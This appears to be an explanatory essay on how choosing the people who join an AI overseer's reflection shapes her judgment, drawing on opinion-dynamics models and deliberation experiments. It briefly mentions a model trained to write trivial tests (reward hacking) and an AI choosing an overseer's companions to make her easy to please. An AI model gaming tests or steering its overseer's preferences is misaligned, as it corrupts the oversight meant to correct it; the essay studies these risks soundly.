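# Choosing the Co-deliberators for an AI Overseer's Collective Reflection

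## The overseer, the reflection and the people added to it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Some proposals name a particular person, the overseer, whose approval or judgment the AI should follow. Since anyone's first reaction can be hasty or ill-informed, these proposals often aim at the overseer's considered judgment, which is what the overseer would conclude after adequate time, information and argument. The reflection procedure is the process meant to produce that judgment, whether it really takes place or a model only predicts its result. It may include co-deliberators, meaning anyone other than the overseer who takes part. Somebody has to choose them, and the choice may change what the overseer concludes.

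### How an approval-directed agent works

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. His example has an overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not be present, because Arthur predicts his ratings. Christiano suggested that the program could be little more than a loop if it had a module that could answer questions in ordinary language. For each action, it would query the module for the rating Hugh would give, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

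The expected rating is an average over what Arthur doesn't know, so his choice depends on the ratings Hugh gives as well as on which action Hugh likes best. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a slower road has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the slower road 0.995, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the slower road.

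A goal-directed agent, by contrast, pursues an outcome by whatever means it expects to work. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions can only be as good as the less able of the two allows. Christiano accepted that limit because he expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, he gets a half-hearted assistant, whereas a badly specified goal could produce one that works against him. To rate actions well enough to guide Arthur, Hugh needs to know what Arthur knows, but he doesn't have to evaluate the whole future of the world.

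*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method descended from this idea. It rewards an AI for each step according to the step's immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. That estimate must not depend on what actually happens afterwards, so training gives the AI no reason to set up tricks that would raise its reward several steps later. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases and then the code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. The model trained on the overseer's approval scored lower on the reward measured in training but much better on separate, high-quality tests. A model trained this way could still gain by misleading the overseer about a single step.

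*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, traces approval feedback to Christiano and describes it as assessment by "a trusted overseer", in the singular. But Farquhar and colleagues allow the approval to come from prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects, all of which involve many people.

### What "at length" leaves open

Christiano's phrase doesn't specify how long Hugh thinks or whom he talks to. Christiano thought that a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be safer than thinking for an extremely long time, which might change Hugh's priorities unexpectedly. He said less about whom Hugh should talk to.

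Christiano's fullest definition of considered judgment is in *implementing our considered judgment*. He imagines receiving a question and spending a few days on it, using reasoning, programming, experiment and conversation, before writing his answer to a file. While he works, he can put any other question to a function J, which replies at once. R[J] is the function that gives the answers he would write with J's help. If J = R[J], further reflection changes nothing, and J represents his considered judgment. Philosophers call this a reflective equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such function exists (if J may randomize its answers), but it doesn't guarantee that the function is any good. Christiano points out that an answer that somehow induced him to repeat it in reply to every question would also be a fixed point.

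During those days he may "consult a friend", but the definition doesn't specify which friend. It holds him and his environment fixed, and the friend is part of that environment. Leaving the friend unspecified is harmless if every sensible friend would lead him to the same conclusion. Otherwise, the friend is a hidden input that may have a large effect, because the same friend is also available for every subsidiary question, and any bias in those answers carries into the main one.

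Christiano also raises an objection that is relevant to adding other people to the reflection, though he doesn't use it that way. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's snap reaction, since the child doesn't know what to ask. He thinks there is a good chance that adults no longer have this problem. But an adult with no experience of a subject may be closer to the child's position, and other people are the obvious remedy.

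Some recent work still treats reflection as something each person does individually. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how much an individual, looking back with the preferences they end up with, still supports the course of events that led there. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), users reflect with a language model, but it helps each of them put their own values into words.

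### The case for company

The best-known proposal to include other people in the reflection, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), is older than any of these. It proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last clause rules out extrapolating who someone would become if they made their decisions "alone in a padded cell". A solitary extrapolation would be less true to life, since people predictably spend their lives among others, and it would miss the social forces that make people nicer. Yudkowsky expected the process to exclude some social influences, such as the most appealing trash television, as not worth extrapolating.

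His scheme doesn't require choosing who takes part, because it starts from everyone alive. He preferred a collective starting point to billions of individual ones because a collective process could later hand decisions back to individuals. A process that began with separate individuals could not revise the rules for how their wishes interact. An approval-directed agent has one overseer, so someone has to choose who joins the overseer's reflection.

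In a later essay, Christiano listed four ways that talking to others helps deliberation. It is a basic part of how people reconcile conflicting desires and decide what they want collectively. Contact with others and their influence help people become who they want to be and keep them sane. Other people have knowledge and experience that one lacks, and may think in ways that improve the group's conclusions. Hearing the strong arguments that a view's serious supporters have found may also help someone evaluate it. He added that these conversations also create opportunities for manipulation.

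These reasons call for different companions. To reconcile conflicting desires, the overseer needs the people who have them. To hear good arguments for a view, the overseer needs people who hold it, who may be people the overseer would never choose to spend a week with. People the overseer already admires seem better suited to helping the overseer become who they want to be.

Philosophers have also debated whether reflecting with other people makes reflection more accurate. In a 2012 book, Hilary Kornblith used findings from psychology to argue that reflection is not a reliable route to the truth. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, replies that Kornblith criticizes individual reflection but neglects reflection among several people.

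Part of the critique is that people can't tell why they believe what they believe. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, subjects chose the stockings at the right end of a display four times as often as those at the left end, but credited the knit or the workmanship. Ambardekar answers that reflection doesn't need this kind of self-knowledge. A detective who suspects the butler can go through the evidence again and find that it points to somebody else, without learning why he suspected the butler.

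The other strand is harder to dismiss. People who reflect tend to keep the view they started with, and sometimes hold it more firmly. Ambardekar grants this for people thinking alone. But other people disagree with us more often than we disagree with ourselves, and we are better at finding flaws in their arguments than in our own. Trouche and colleagues showed participants their own arguments as if they were someone else's, and over half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument. On a three-question test that invites wrong intuitive answers, 83% of people working alone missed at least one question, while in groups of three or more, according to figures Ambardekar cites, nobody missed any.

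Those impressive numbers come from puzzles with a right answer, which one person can see and then demonstrate to the rest. No comparable demonstration settles how much an AI owes the person using it. For moral questions, Ambardekar relies on history, such as the decades of public debate that turned British opinion against slavery, though he concedes that debate in the United States ended in civil war. He concludes only that the case against solitary reflection doesn't carry over to social reflection, which does better under some conditions and worse under others. For instance, views grow more extreme when a group has too many like-minded people.

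### An example: should the AI tell?

From here on, this report uses an invented question: should an AI tell a third party that its user is deceiving them? For example, a man selling a car might have the AI draft his messages to a buyer, and the AI might come across a repair report that he is hiding. The overseer must judge such cases in general, on a scale from 1 (never tell) to 10 (always tell). It starts at 6, which leans slightly towards telling because the midpoint is 5.5.

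Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, treat disclosure about a user as a possible exception to confidentiality, like those that bind a doctor. They discuss a smart speaker that records the planning of a terrorist attack, and a smart house that detects marijuana smoke from a teenager's room and calls the police. They report that the machine's duty is unclear in both cases.

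Part of the difficulty is factual and depends on how often the AI is right that a deception is going on. For example, the buyer may already have seen the report. It also matters whether someone could plant false evidence so that the AI smears an innocent user, and whether users would stop confiding in an AI that might inform on them. Slavkovik and colleagues want verification and safeguards against false reports and gaming when a machine reports on the company that made it, and the same worries apply to reports about users.

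The rest concerns values, where law and AI research have different starting points. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the American legal rule that an agent must "act loyally for the principal's benefit" (the principal is the person the agent works for). *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) would train AI agents to be loyal except when their actions violate the law. *Loyal Agents* (2026) goes further and puts the welfare of third parties ahead of loyalty. An evasive but lawful sales pitch could be acceptable under the first limit but not the second. *Loyal Agents* also treats the border between acceptable vagueness in negotiation and deception as an open question, so even the word "deceiving" in the example is not purely factual.

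Let p be the probability that the AI is right about the deception, b the good a correct warning does minus the harm of breaching confidence, and c the harm of a false accusation. On average, telling does more good than harm when p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p > c / (b + c). An overseer who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a correct warning is good should want the AI to be more than 75% sure before telling. Evidence can establish p. The ratio of c to b depends partly on facts about what happens to people, but mostly on how much the overseer thinks those things matter.

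So overseers can give the same 6 for different reasons. An overseer who holds back because she doubts the AI's accuracy should give a higher number when somebody shows her that it is nearly always right. One who holds back because she values confidentiality has much less reason to change her answer. In Yudkowsky's simple example of a factual mistake, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Telling Fred where it is changes which box he asks for, but he still wants the diamond. A companion who persuades the overseer to care less about confidentiality has changed what she values, and it is harder to say whether the new answer is still hers.

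### Who joins, and with what power

Co-deliberators might come from any of five groups, or candidate pools. For the car question, like-minded peers would be colleagues who share the overseer's general outlook. A random sample of the public would be ordinary citizens chosen by lot. Domain experts might include fraud investigators and lawyers who know agency law. A deliberately diverse group could set a privacy campaigner against a consumer advocate. The people affected would be users of such AI systems and the people those users deal with.

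A co-deliberator's power matters as much as their views. In an advisory role, a co-deliberator only speaks to the overseer, who then judges alone. Christiano's friend is an adviser, since Christiano writes the answer himself. In a deciding role, the co-deliberator shares the final say. Suppose four people who all favour 9 join an overseer who favours 6. If the five decide by averaging, the result is 8.4, even if the overseer still favours 6. If the four only advise, the result is whatever the overseer favours after hearing them, which might be 9, or still 6, or 4 if their arguments were bad enough to push the overseer away from their view.

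People can welcome advice that doesn't flatter them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who read advice on dilemmas favoured an AI adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended a different decision. This is evidence about what people like in an adviser, but it doesn't show that having one improves their judgement.

Four criteria apply to each pool. Information is what the co-deliberators add to the facts, arguments and experiences the overseer already has. Legitimacy is the result's standing to bind other people or be accepted by them. It matters here because the buyer and the seller never chose this overseer, and *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) reports wide agreement among political theorists that democratic decisions require informed discussion by the people involved in or subject to them, as well as a vote.

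The risk of group polarization is that discussion will push a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned. For example, a group whose average starts around 6 might finish at 7 or 8 with no new fact to justify the move. Fidelity is the degree to which the result is still the overseer's own judgment, rather than one substituted by the people added to the reflection.

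## What it means for the result to stay faithful to the overseer

Suppose the overseer starts at 6 on the car question, spends a week discussing it with four other people, and finishes at 4.8. Her answer has crossed the midpoint of 5.5, so an AI that follows her will now lean towards keeping the seller's secret. She may have learned something, or she may have liked her companions and moved towards their views. Her new answer is 4.8 either way, but it is clearly still her own judgment only if she changed it because of something she learned.

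### How far company moves a view

The simplest model treats her final view as a weighted average:

final view = (1 − a) × starting view + a × the company's mean

Here a is the weight the overseer gives her co-deliberators, from 0 to 1. If she starts at 6 and a is 0.4, co-deliberators who average 7 bring her to 6.4, those who average 5 bring her to 5.6, and those who average 3 bring her to 4.8. An average below 4.75 moves her across the midpoint. Whoever chooses the co-deliberators can therefore choose her answer, within limits, without telling her anything false.

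This formula is one step of the French-DeGroot model. Each person in a group holds an opinion, expressed as a number, and assigns every member, including themselves, a weight. Each person's weights add up to 1. In every round, each person's new opinion is the weighted average of everyone's previous opinions. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model so that a person takes a share λ of each new opinion from this weighted average and the remaining 1 − λ from the opinion they started with. Someone with λ = 0 never changes their opinion, and if everyone has λ = 1, the model is the same as French-DeGroot.

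The anchor makes a large difference when reflection is long. Suppose the companions all stay at 3 and the overseer gives them a weight of 0.4 each round. Without an anchor, she moves from 6 to 4.8, then 4.08, then 3.65, and eventually to 3, where her starting view no longer has any influence. If the anchor supplies 0.6 of each new opinion and the companions supply the rest, she stays at 4.8 however long they talk. So if real people are weakly anchored, giving an overseer more time with companions whose views don't change makes the result less her own.

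The result also depends on who listens to whom. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes a group of three where the middle person hears both of the others, but each of them hears only the middle person. Everyone gives equal weight to each opinion they hear and to their own. The group eventually agrees, and the middle person's starting opinion has 3/7 of the weight in the result, against 2/7 for each of the others. If the overseer starts at 6 and her two companions at 3, they settle at about 4.3 if she is in the middle and about 3.9 if she isn't.

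No choice of weights can take anyone outside the range of the starting opinions. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so each new opinion lies between the lowest and highest of the previous round. An anchor doesn't change this, because it only pulls people back towards opinions within the starting range. If the overseer and her company all start between 5 and 7, she finishes between 5 and 7. Averaging therefore cannot explain group polarization that carries people past where any of them began.

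The anchored model's predictions came close to people's final opinions in a small-group experiment described in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020). Thirty groups of four people discussed dilemmas such as whether to put an inheritance into safe or risky securities. Each participant wrote down how confident they would need to be, from 0 to 1, before taking the risk, then wrote down a second figure after fifteen minutes of discussion. They also divided up a set of chips to show how much influence they had given each member of the group, including themselves.

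But the chips record only how much influence each person had. Someone might give most of her chips to the colleague with the best argument, or to the colleague whose approval she wanted. The model's history has the same ambiguity. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, the social psychologist John French was trying to measure social power, a person's ability to control what a group does, while the statistician Morris DeGroot wanted to help experts pool their probability estimates. The same equation served both purposes. Later work by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo, summarized by UC Santa Barbara, found that discussion can bring a group to agree on either a true or a false position, depending on who influences whom, even when one member could explain to another how to find the right answer.

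To tell learning from capture, one has to look at which of the overseer's beliefs or values changed, and why. Consider again the overseer who dreads false accusations and so wants the AI to be 75% sure before it tells. She believes it is usually about 60% sure. One group of co-deliberators shows her test records that put the figure at 90%. Another doesn't dispute the 60% but persuades her that a false accusation is only as bad as a correct warning is good, which lowers her threshold to 50%. Both groups lead her to want the AI to tell rather than hold back. The first taught her a fact. The second may also have taught her something, for instance if she met a buyer whose brakes had failed and understood for the first time what harm a hidden repair report can do. Or she may simply have come to admire a persuasive consumer advocate.

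### Three tests of fidelity

One possible test is whether the overseer would endorse the result now, before any discussion. This protects strongly against capture, but it also rules out much learning. The overseer who believes the AI is 60% sure would reject a 9, although she would reach it herself after reading the test records. Someone could show her the records along with the 9, but then she has begun to reflect, and someone has chosen what she reads. The test is also too lenient toward companions who leave her view unchanged. If they politely avoid every awkward subject, her answer stays at 6 and she endorses it, even if ten minutes with a fraud investigator would have changed her mind.

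A second test is whether she endorses, in advance, the way the change comes about. She might agree to be swayed by evidence and by arguments she has had time to check, but not by flattery or exhaustion. The test therefore still allows surprising conclusions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a problem for it with a hypothetical novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who agreed in advance to read serious books has agreed to read this one. She would call its effect brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. If somebody warns her what the novel does and she strikes it off the list, she is judging the method by whether she likes the result, which is the endorse-now test again. Advance endorsement can also be too strict. If a cheated buyer rings her by mistake and describes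 the accident, she may learn a lot from a conversation she never agreed to have.

Carlsmith considers a helpful criterion, which is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could convince you of anything gives you little reason to believe whatever he chose to argue for. We can apply this test to co-deliberators by imagining the same colleague arguing for a different conclusion. If he would have moved the overseer to 8 by favouring 8, and to 3 by favouring 3, his arguments weren't what moved her.

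The criterion catches deference well, but Carlsmith points out that it is both too broad and too narrow. It flags the attachment people form to whatever home town and family they happen to have, though few of them regard this as brainwashing. The egoist novel passes easily because it works only through what it says. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people give up all their other values to eat more of it. From the inside, this might feel like being convinced of a moral view about sweets.

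The remaining test is to run the overseer's reflection several times with different companions and see whether the result stays the same. If it does, no single group of companions can have decided it. But the runs might agree because every group exposes her to the same bad influence. If the novel is on every reading list, every run ends in egoism. Carlsmith worries about an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, however hard he tries to avoid it. The runs might also disagree because one group has relevant facts that the others lack. If only one group in five includes the investigator who knows how often the AI is right, that run may end at 9 and the others at 6, and 9 is the best guide to her considered judgment. So the comparison is only fair between groups that give her the same facts.

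Asking the overseer afterwards whether she is happy with where she ended up, which is roughly the "reflective endorsement" of *Constructive Alignment*, would not show that the result is faithful to her, because a captured overseer would also say yes. For an AI, this standard is worse than uninformative, because the AI can affect the answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and finds that common training practices most resemble objectives that reward the AI for influencing its users' preferences or locking them in. If an AI helped choose the overseer's co-deliberators and she then rated it after the reflection, it would have a reason to choose people who made her easy to please.

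### Why there is no neutral way to choose

Advance endorsement seems the most promising of the three tests, since it allows for learning and doesn't require running anyone's life several times. But it relies on the overseer's current opinions about how to reflect, and Carlsmith has argued that those opinions have no special authority. His target is the view that what you should value is whatever an idealized version of you would value. The argument goes roughly like this:

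1. People don't have a list of values stored separately from their beliefs, desires and habits of thought. So an idealization procedure can't simply hold someone's values fixed and improve the rest. It has to work out what the values are.
2. Not every procedure counts. Enough rewiring could make a brain want anything at all.
3. Something must therefore pick out the procedures that count. It could be a standard independent of the person's attitudes, or the person's actual attitudes, or the attitudes they would have once idealized.
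4. An independent standard doesn't settle enough. Full information is the best candidate, but fully informed versions of the same person could still resolve their inner conflicts differently, or end up in different places because they learned things in a different order. Adding a requirement such as empathy or calm adds a value judgment.
5. Actual attitudes may conflict with one another about how to reflect. They may also be mistaken, and if they set the standard, nothing is left to check them against.
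6. Idealized attitudes lead in a circle, because someone must first say how to idealize them. It isn't enough that a procedure wins the approval of whoever comes out of it, since a good brainwashing would do that too.
7. So no procedure has a privileged claim to reveal what a person values.

The choice may not matter if all sensible procedures lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith accepts that they might, and that a rough answer may often be good enough. He also doesn't think reflection is useless. He sees the idealized selves as possible advisers, and thinks it is up to you how far to trust them.

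The overseer faces the same three options when she chooses her co-deliberators. She could use an independent rule, such as a lottery or an invitation to everyone with relevant information. But a lottery needs a population to draw from, and people disagree about what is relevant. For example, a fraud investigator would want to know the AI's error rate, while a priest might care more about how secrecy affects the seller.

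She could go by her present taste and invite people who strike her as sensible. If they average 7, the formula puts her at 6.4, but if her taste were for people who average 5, she would finish at 5.6. Her taste determines that difference of 0.8 before anyone speaks, yet the discussion may look to her like independent support for what she already thought. The taste is at least her own, though, which a lottery's choice would not be.

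If she instead invites the people she would choose after careful reflection, she still has to do that reflecting in someone's company, which may shape her choice. After a month with privacy campaigners, she may well say they were the right people to ask, but a month with consumer advocates could leave her just as sure about consumer advocates.

### What companions do without arguing

Gloor reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about the practical details. He imagines a comfortable retreat with an AI adviser, where a person can take as long as they like, hold simulated conversations with famous philosophers, and run experiments on copies of themselves. Someone still has to make judgment calls about how to set it up, including whether to provide company. Years alone could make the person lonely and bored, which might distort the outcome. Adding people would help, but they would likely influence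 the reflection.

Gloor mentions two ways this could happen. One is social signaling, which means saying or doing things partly to show something about oneself. An overseer may want to look principled among campaigners, or careful among lawyers. The other is sympathy for the values of loved ones. If the overseer brings her brother, who sells used cars, she will probably think more kindly of sellers, even if he never mentions the question. Banning argument, or checking every argument for errors, wouldn't remove these influences, because they aren't arguments.

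Other choices interact with this one. The order in which she meets people and the way each of them frames the question may matter. It is also unclear whether she should want an atmosphere free of rivalry. Gloor cites the AI safety writer Wei Dai, who has pointed out that ordinary human discussion is closely tied to competition for status and resources. Without that competition, people might think more carefully, but they might also adopt extreme values that they could never live by in normal life.

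Gloor distinguishes conservative reflection, in which people protect some convictions from the start, from open-minded reflection, in which they try to learn as much as possible before committing to anything. He thinks that neither is best for everyone and that the extremes of both are a mistake for most people. One of his reasons is that setting up a reflection already requires judgments about whom and what to trust. If the overseer is qualified to make those judgments in advance, she may also be qualified to settle some moral questions in advance. For example, she could decide beforehand that an AI must always report a planned murder, and let her companions influence her only on lesser deceptions like the car sale. That would keep the result faithful to her view on murder, but if that view is wrong, her companions can't correct it.

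### When different company gives different answers

Some experiments come close to rerunning the same discussion with different people. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments and randomly assigned the participants in each to ten separate "worlds". In the first experiment, participants said whether they agreed with statements about 20 unfamiliar issues. In eight of the worlds they could see which party's supporters had agreed more so far, and in the other two they couldn't.

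On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For instance, a majority of Democrats supported a statement about students' character in one world while Republicans opposed it, but the parties' positions were reversed in four other worlds. The party split among later respondents correlated more strongly with the split among the first ten people to answer (0.67) than with the split in the worlds without influence (0.18).

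Participants saw no arguments, only which party was ahead, so they were influenced without learning anything about the issues. The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm opinions. An overseer who has thought about a question for years should be harder to move, but hardly anyone has thought for years about whether an AI should expose its user's lies.

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, worked out when this divergence can happen. Suppose people choose in turn between two options, seeing which is more popular. Let d be the difference between the options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular, which measures how much more appealing one is than the other. Let M be the increase in an option's chances of being chosen when it moves from just behind to just ahead. If M is greater than d, the less appealing option can take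 the lead by luck and keep it. With M = 0.2 and d = 0.1, this will happen in at least 13% of runs.

They then reanalysed three experiments, including the one on party opinions. The less appealing side finished ahead in at least one run for 28 of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, but for only 5 of the 26 where M was smaller. On seven questions that were mostly about taste, such as which of two artworks people preferred, the less appealing option never won, even when the experimenters gave it a false head start of about 110 votes to 10. It did win on some trivia questions with a correct answer. How far the overseer's own reasons outweigh the pull of a majority therefore seems to matter more than whether her question is about facts or values. However, these experiments used long chains of strangers who each answered once, and a week of conversation gives people more chance to correct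 one another.

Different answers don't always come from different co-deliberators, either. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten agents who reflected without influencing one another. Each agent used a rule to sort a series of cases. A case was a string of five yes-or-no features, and the rule accepted any case close enough to a central example. Some cases came with an intuition. If the intuition conflicted with the rule, the agent could drop the intuition, change the central example, make the rule stricter or looser, or come back to the case later. Every agent in the model is guaranteed to eventually bring its rule and its cases into agreement.

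When the agents started with different rules, they usually ended in nearly ten different places. They often diverged even when they all started with the same rule, and the more intuitions they had, the more they diverged. They converged well only if they also had the same habits for handling clashes, ranked the features the same way, had the same number of intuitions, and met the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would share all of this.

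If an overseer reflects twice, most of these things stay the same, but she may well meet the cases in a different order, so two runs with the same co-deliberators could disagree. Measuring how much the choice of co-deliberators affects the answer would require comparing how much answers vary between sets of co-deliberators with how much they vary across runs with the same set. No real person can do this, since she would remember the earlier runs. The available substitutes are a model of the overseer or, more crudely, separate groups of similar people that later reconvene.

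Suppose someone has done all this, and one company still takes the overseer to 4 while another takes her to 8. Both gave her the same facts, and she endorsed both in advance. Gloor would say that her values may be under-defined, meaning that even all the facts about her beliefs and psychology don't single out one set of values as hers. In that case neither result distorts what she really thinks, because she has no more definite view on this question.

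Values can be under-defined to different degrees, and Gloor doesn't think this is always a problem. An overseer who understands that her values may be under-defined can reasonably accept this. It becomes a problem if she would have reflected differently had she known. For example, she might have avoided forming her own convictions because she assumed that a correct answer would eventually emerge.

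Fidelity still rules some answers out. Carlsmith remarks that although his idealized selves may disagree, probably few of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly sure that devoting his life to it would be a mistake. Likewise, if every run ends between 4 and 8, the AI has no support for never telling or for always telling. But 4 and 8 give opposite advice about the man selling his car, and the AI has to choose. Averaging them to get 6 wouldn't avoid the problem, because the average depends on how many companies of each kind somebody decided to include. Since fidelity can't settle which company to use, the argument for one over another has to rest on what its members know, how they behave as a group, and whether buyers and sellers have reason to accept the result.

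## Like-minded peers

An overseer choosing her co-deliberators will probably think first of people like herself. For the car question, these would be colleagues who share her general outlook. They already understand her concerns, and she can expect a pleasant week with them. But psychologists have known since around 1970 that when people who agree discuss a question, they often end up with a stronger version of their original view.

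### Three kinds of peer

"Peer" can mean someone who shares the overseer's values, someone who knows about as much as she does, or someone she trusts. These may be three different people. For example, one colleague might care about confidentiality as much as she does but have never seen a test of the AI's accuracy. Another might have read the same test records as she has but would have the AI report nearly every user. She might completely trust an old friend who has never thought about AI.

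Shared values help with fidelity. Suppose a colleague weighs a false accusation against a correct warning just as the overseer does, but favours 8 where she favours 6. Their disagreement must come from a fact or a step of reasoning, so they can look for it. If she then moves to 8, her values haven't changed. She could be less sure of that if the colleague's values differed from hers. But a colleague who shares her values will find it hard to show her that those values need improving. If neither of them has ever met a buyer hurt by a hidden fault, they may both underrate what a warning is worth.

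Peers who share knowledge and premises can deliberate in more depth. They don't need to spend the first two days on how an AI could mistake a joke for a fraud, or why someone might plant a false repair report, so they can start with hard cases, such as a seller who believes his own evasions. But they may also share errors. If they all rely on the same test records and those records overstate the AI's accuracy, none of them will notice.

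Trust lowers the risk of manipulation that Christiano saw in conversation. One respondent feared that persuasion could become so powerful that only small, high-trust communities could still deliberate, and that they couldn't pass on what they learned to people who didn't trust them. But the overseer will probably check a friend's argument less carefully than a stranger's, which is a mistake if the friend is honest but wrong.

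Most experiments on like-minded groups select people by their opinion on the question under discussion. This differs somewhat from selecting them for values, knowledge or trust, since people can hold the same opinion for different reasons. Still, an overseer who picks people with her outlook will usually get people who lean towards her opinion.

### The Colorado experiment

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested such groups in *What happened on deliberation day?* (2007). They recruited 63 adults from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. In ten like-minded groups, the participants discussed a treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. They had 15 minutes for each subject and were told to seek a consensus. Each person privately rated their views on a ten-point scale before and after the discussions.

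In 26 of the 30 discussions, participants' individual views moved further in the direction their group already leaned. The average gap in opinion between the two cities grew from 4.59 to 6.24 points, while the median spread within a group fell from 1.17 to 0.69.

If the two cities contributed equally to the wider gap, each moved by about 0.8 points. That shift would take an overseer from 6 to nearly 7 in 15 minutes. The private ratings also suggest that people weren't just pretending to agree with the group.

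Averaging can explain why the spread narrowed, but it can explain a shift in a group's average only if members with stronger views also have more influence. The experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from who was in the groups, because all the groups were like-minded and all had to seek a consensus.

### Why like-minded groups move

Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, describe the two main explanations that psychologists have proposed.

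One problem with like-minded peers is that the group hears a lopsided set of arguments. When most members lean the same way, most of their arguments favour that side, and they tend to treat the collection as if it were balanced. Suppose the overseer and four colleagues can each think of two different reasons for the AI to tell, and all five have the same reason against, that users expect confidentiality. After the discussion, each of them knows ten reasons for telling and one against. All eleven may be good reasons. But if there are another nine reasons against that none of the five has thought of, the discussion has made the overseer more confident without making her judgment more reliable.

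The other explanation is social comparison. People want the group's approval, and a like-minded group tends to admire members who hold its shared view strongly. An overseer who thinks of herself as tough on fraud may be content with 6 until she learns that her colleagues are all at 7. To remain the tough one, she has to go to 8. She can make this shift without hearing any argument, just by learning her colleagues' positions.

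These explanations have different consequences for fidelity. An overseer who changes her view because of a lopsided set of arguments has at least responded to reasons, and someone could correct the result by supplying the missing arguments. If she changed it to keep her standing among her colleagues, supplying arguments wouldn't help much. Having her colleagues write down their views privately instead of announcing them would help more.

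Lindell and colleagues also report Sunstein's view that a strong feeling of belonging makes polarization worse. On this view, real colleagues are at greater risk than strangers in an experiment. They have worked together for years, eat lunch together and may depend on one another for promotion, so they have much more to lose by disagreeing.

### Changing the company and changing the rules

Two later experiments in Finland looked separately at who was in the group and how the group talked. Both used enclaves, discussion groups whose members begin with similar views.

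In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) compared deliberation in like-minded and mixed groups. They sent a survey about immigration to 12,000 adults around Turku and combined the answers to 14 questions into a score from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only filled in surveys. Each mixed group had four restrictive and four permissive members.

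In the end 207 people came for a day of discussion. They all heard the same factual briefing and then talked for about four hours, including lunch. Each group had a trained moderator and written rules about respecting other opinions, justifying one's own and staying open to other points of view.

| Participants | Number | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, like-minded groups | 42 | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 |
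| Restrictive, mixed groups | 44 | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 |
| Restrictive, surveys only | 194 | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 |
| Permissive, like-minded groups | 77 | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 |
| Permissive, mixed groups | 44 | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 |
| Permissive, surveys only | 175 | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 |

Restrictive participants became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, the opposite of polarization. Three weeks later, their average score had risen further, to 6.15. By then, 11 of the 42 scored above 7.5, on the permissive side of the scale, compared with 13 of the 44 who had been in mixed groups. Permissive participants in like-minded groups became slightly more permissive.

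The control group makes this result look less reassuring. Its restrictive members also became more tolerant, by 0.50, without discussing anything. They may have thought about the subject after the first survey, or some may have scored unusually low the first time by chance and then returned to their normal level (regression to the mean). Restrictive people in like-minded groups became more tolerant by only 0.17 more than those in the control group. Permissive people in like-minded groups moved 0.80 further in the direction they leaned than those in the control group, because the latter had moved the other way.

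This comparison is rough, since the restrictive members of like-minded groups happened to start out more moderate than those in the control group and so had less room to drift back. But it suggests that the permissive like-minded groups did polarize, and that something pushed all the discussion groups towards tolerance. Perhaps the arguments for tolerance were better. Participants may also have felt that tolerance was the respectable answer, although the surveys were anonymous and the shift continued after they had gone home. Recruitment may have mattered too, because invitees with the most restrictive views tended to stay away.

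The participants' average share of correct answers on ten questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, and like-minded groups gained about as much as mixed ones. But the gains came on the questions that the briefing covered. On this evidence, the overseer's peers wouldn't make her misinformed, but she couldn't rely on them to inform her and would need someone to provide the facts.

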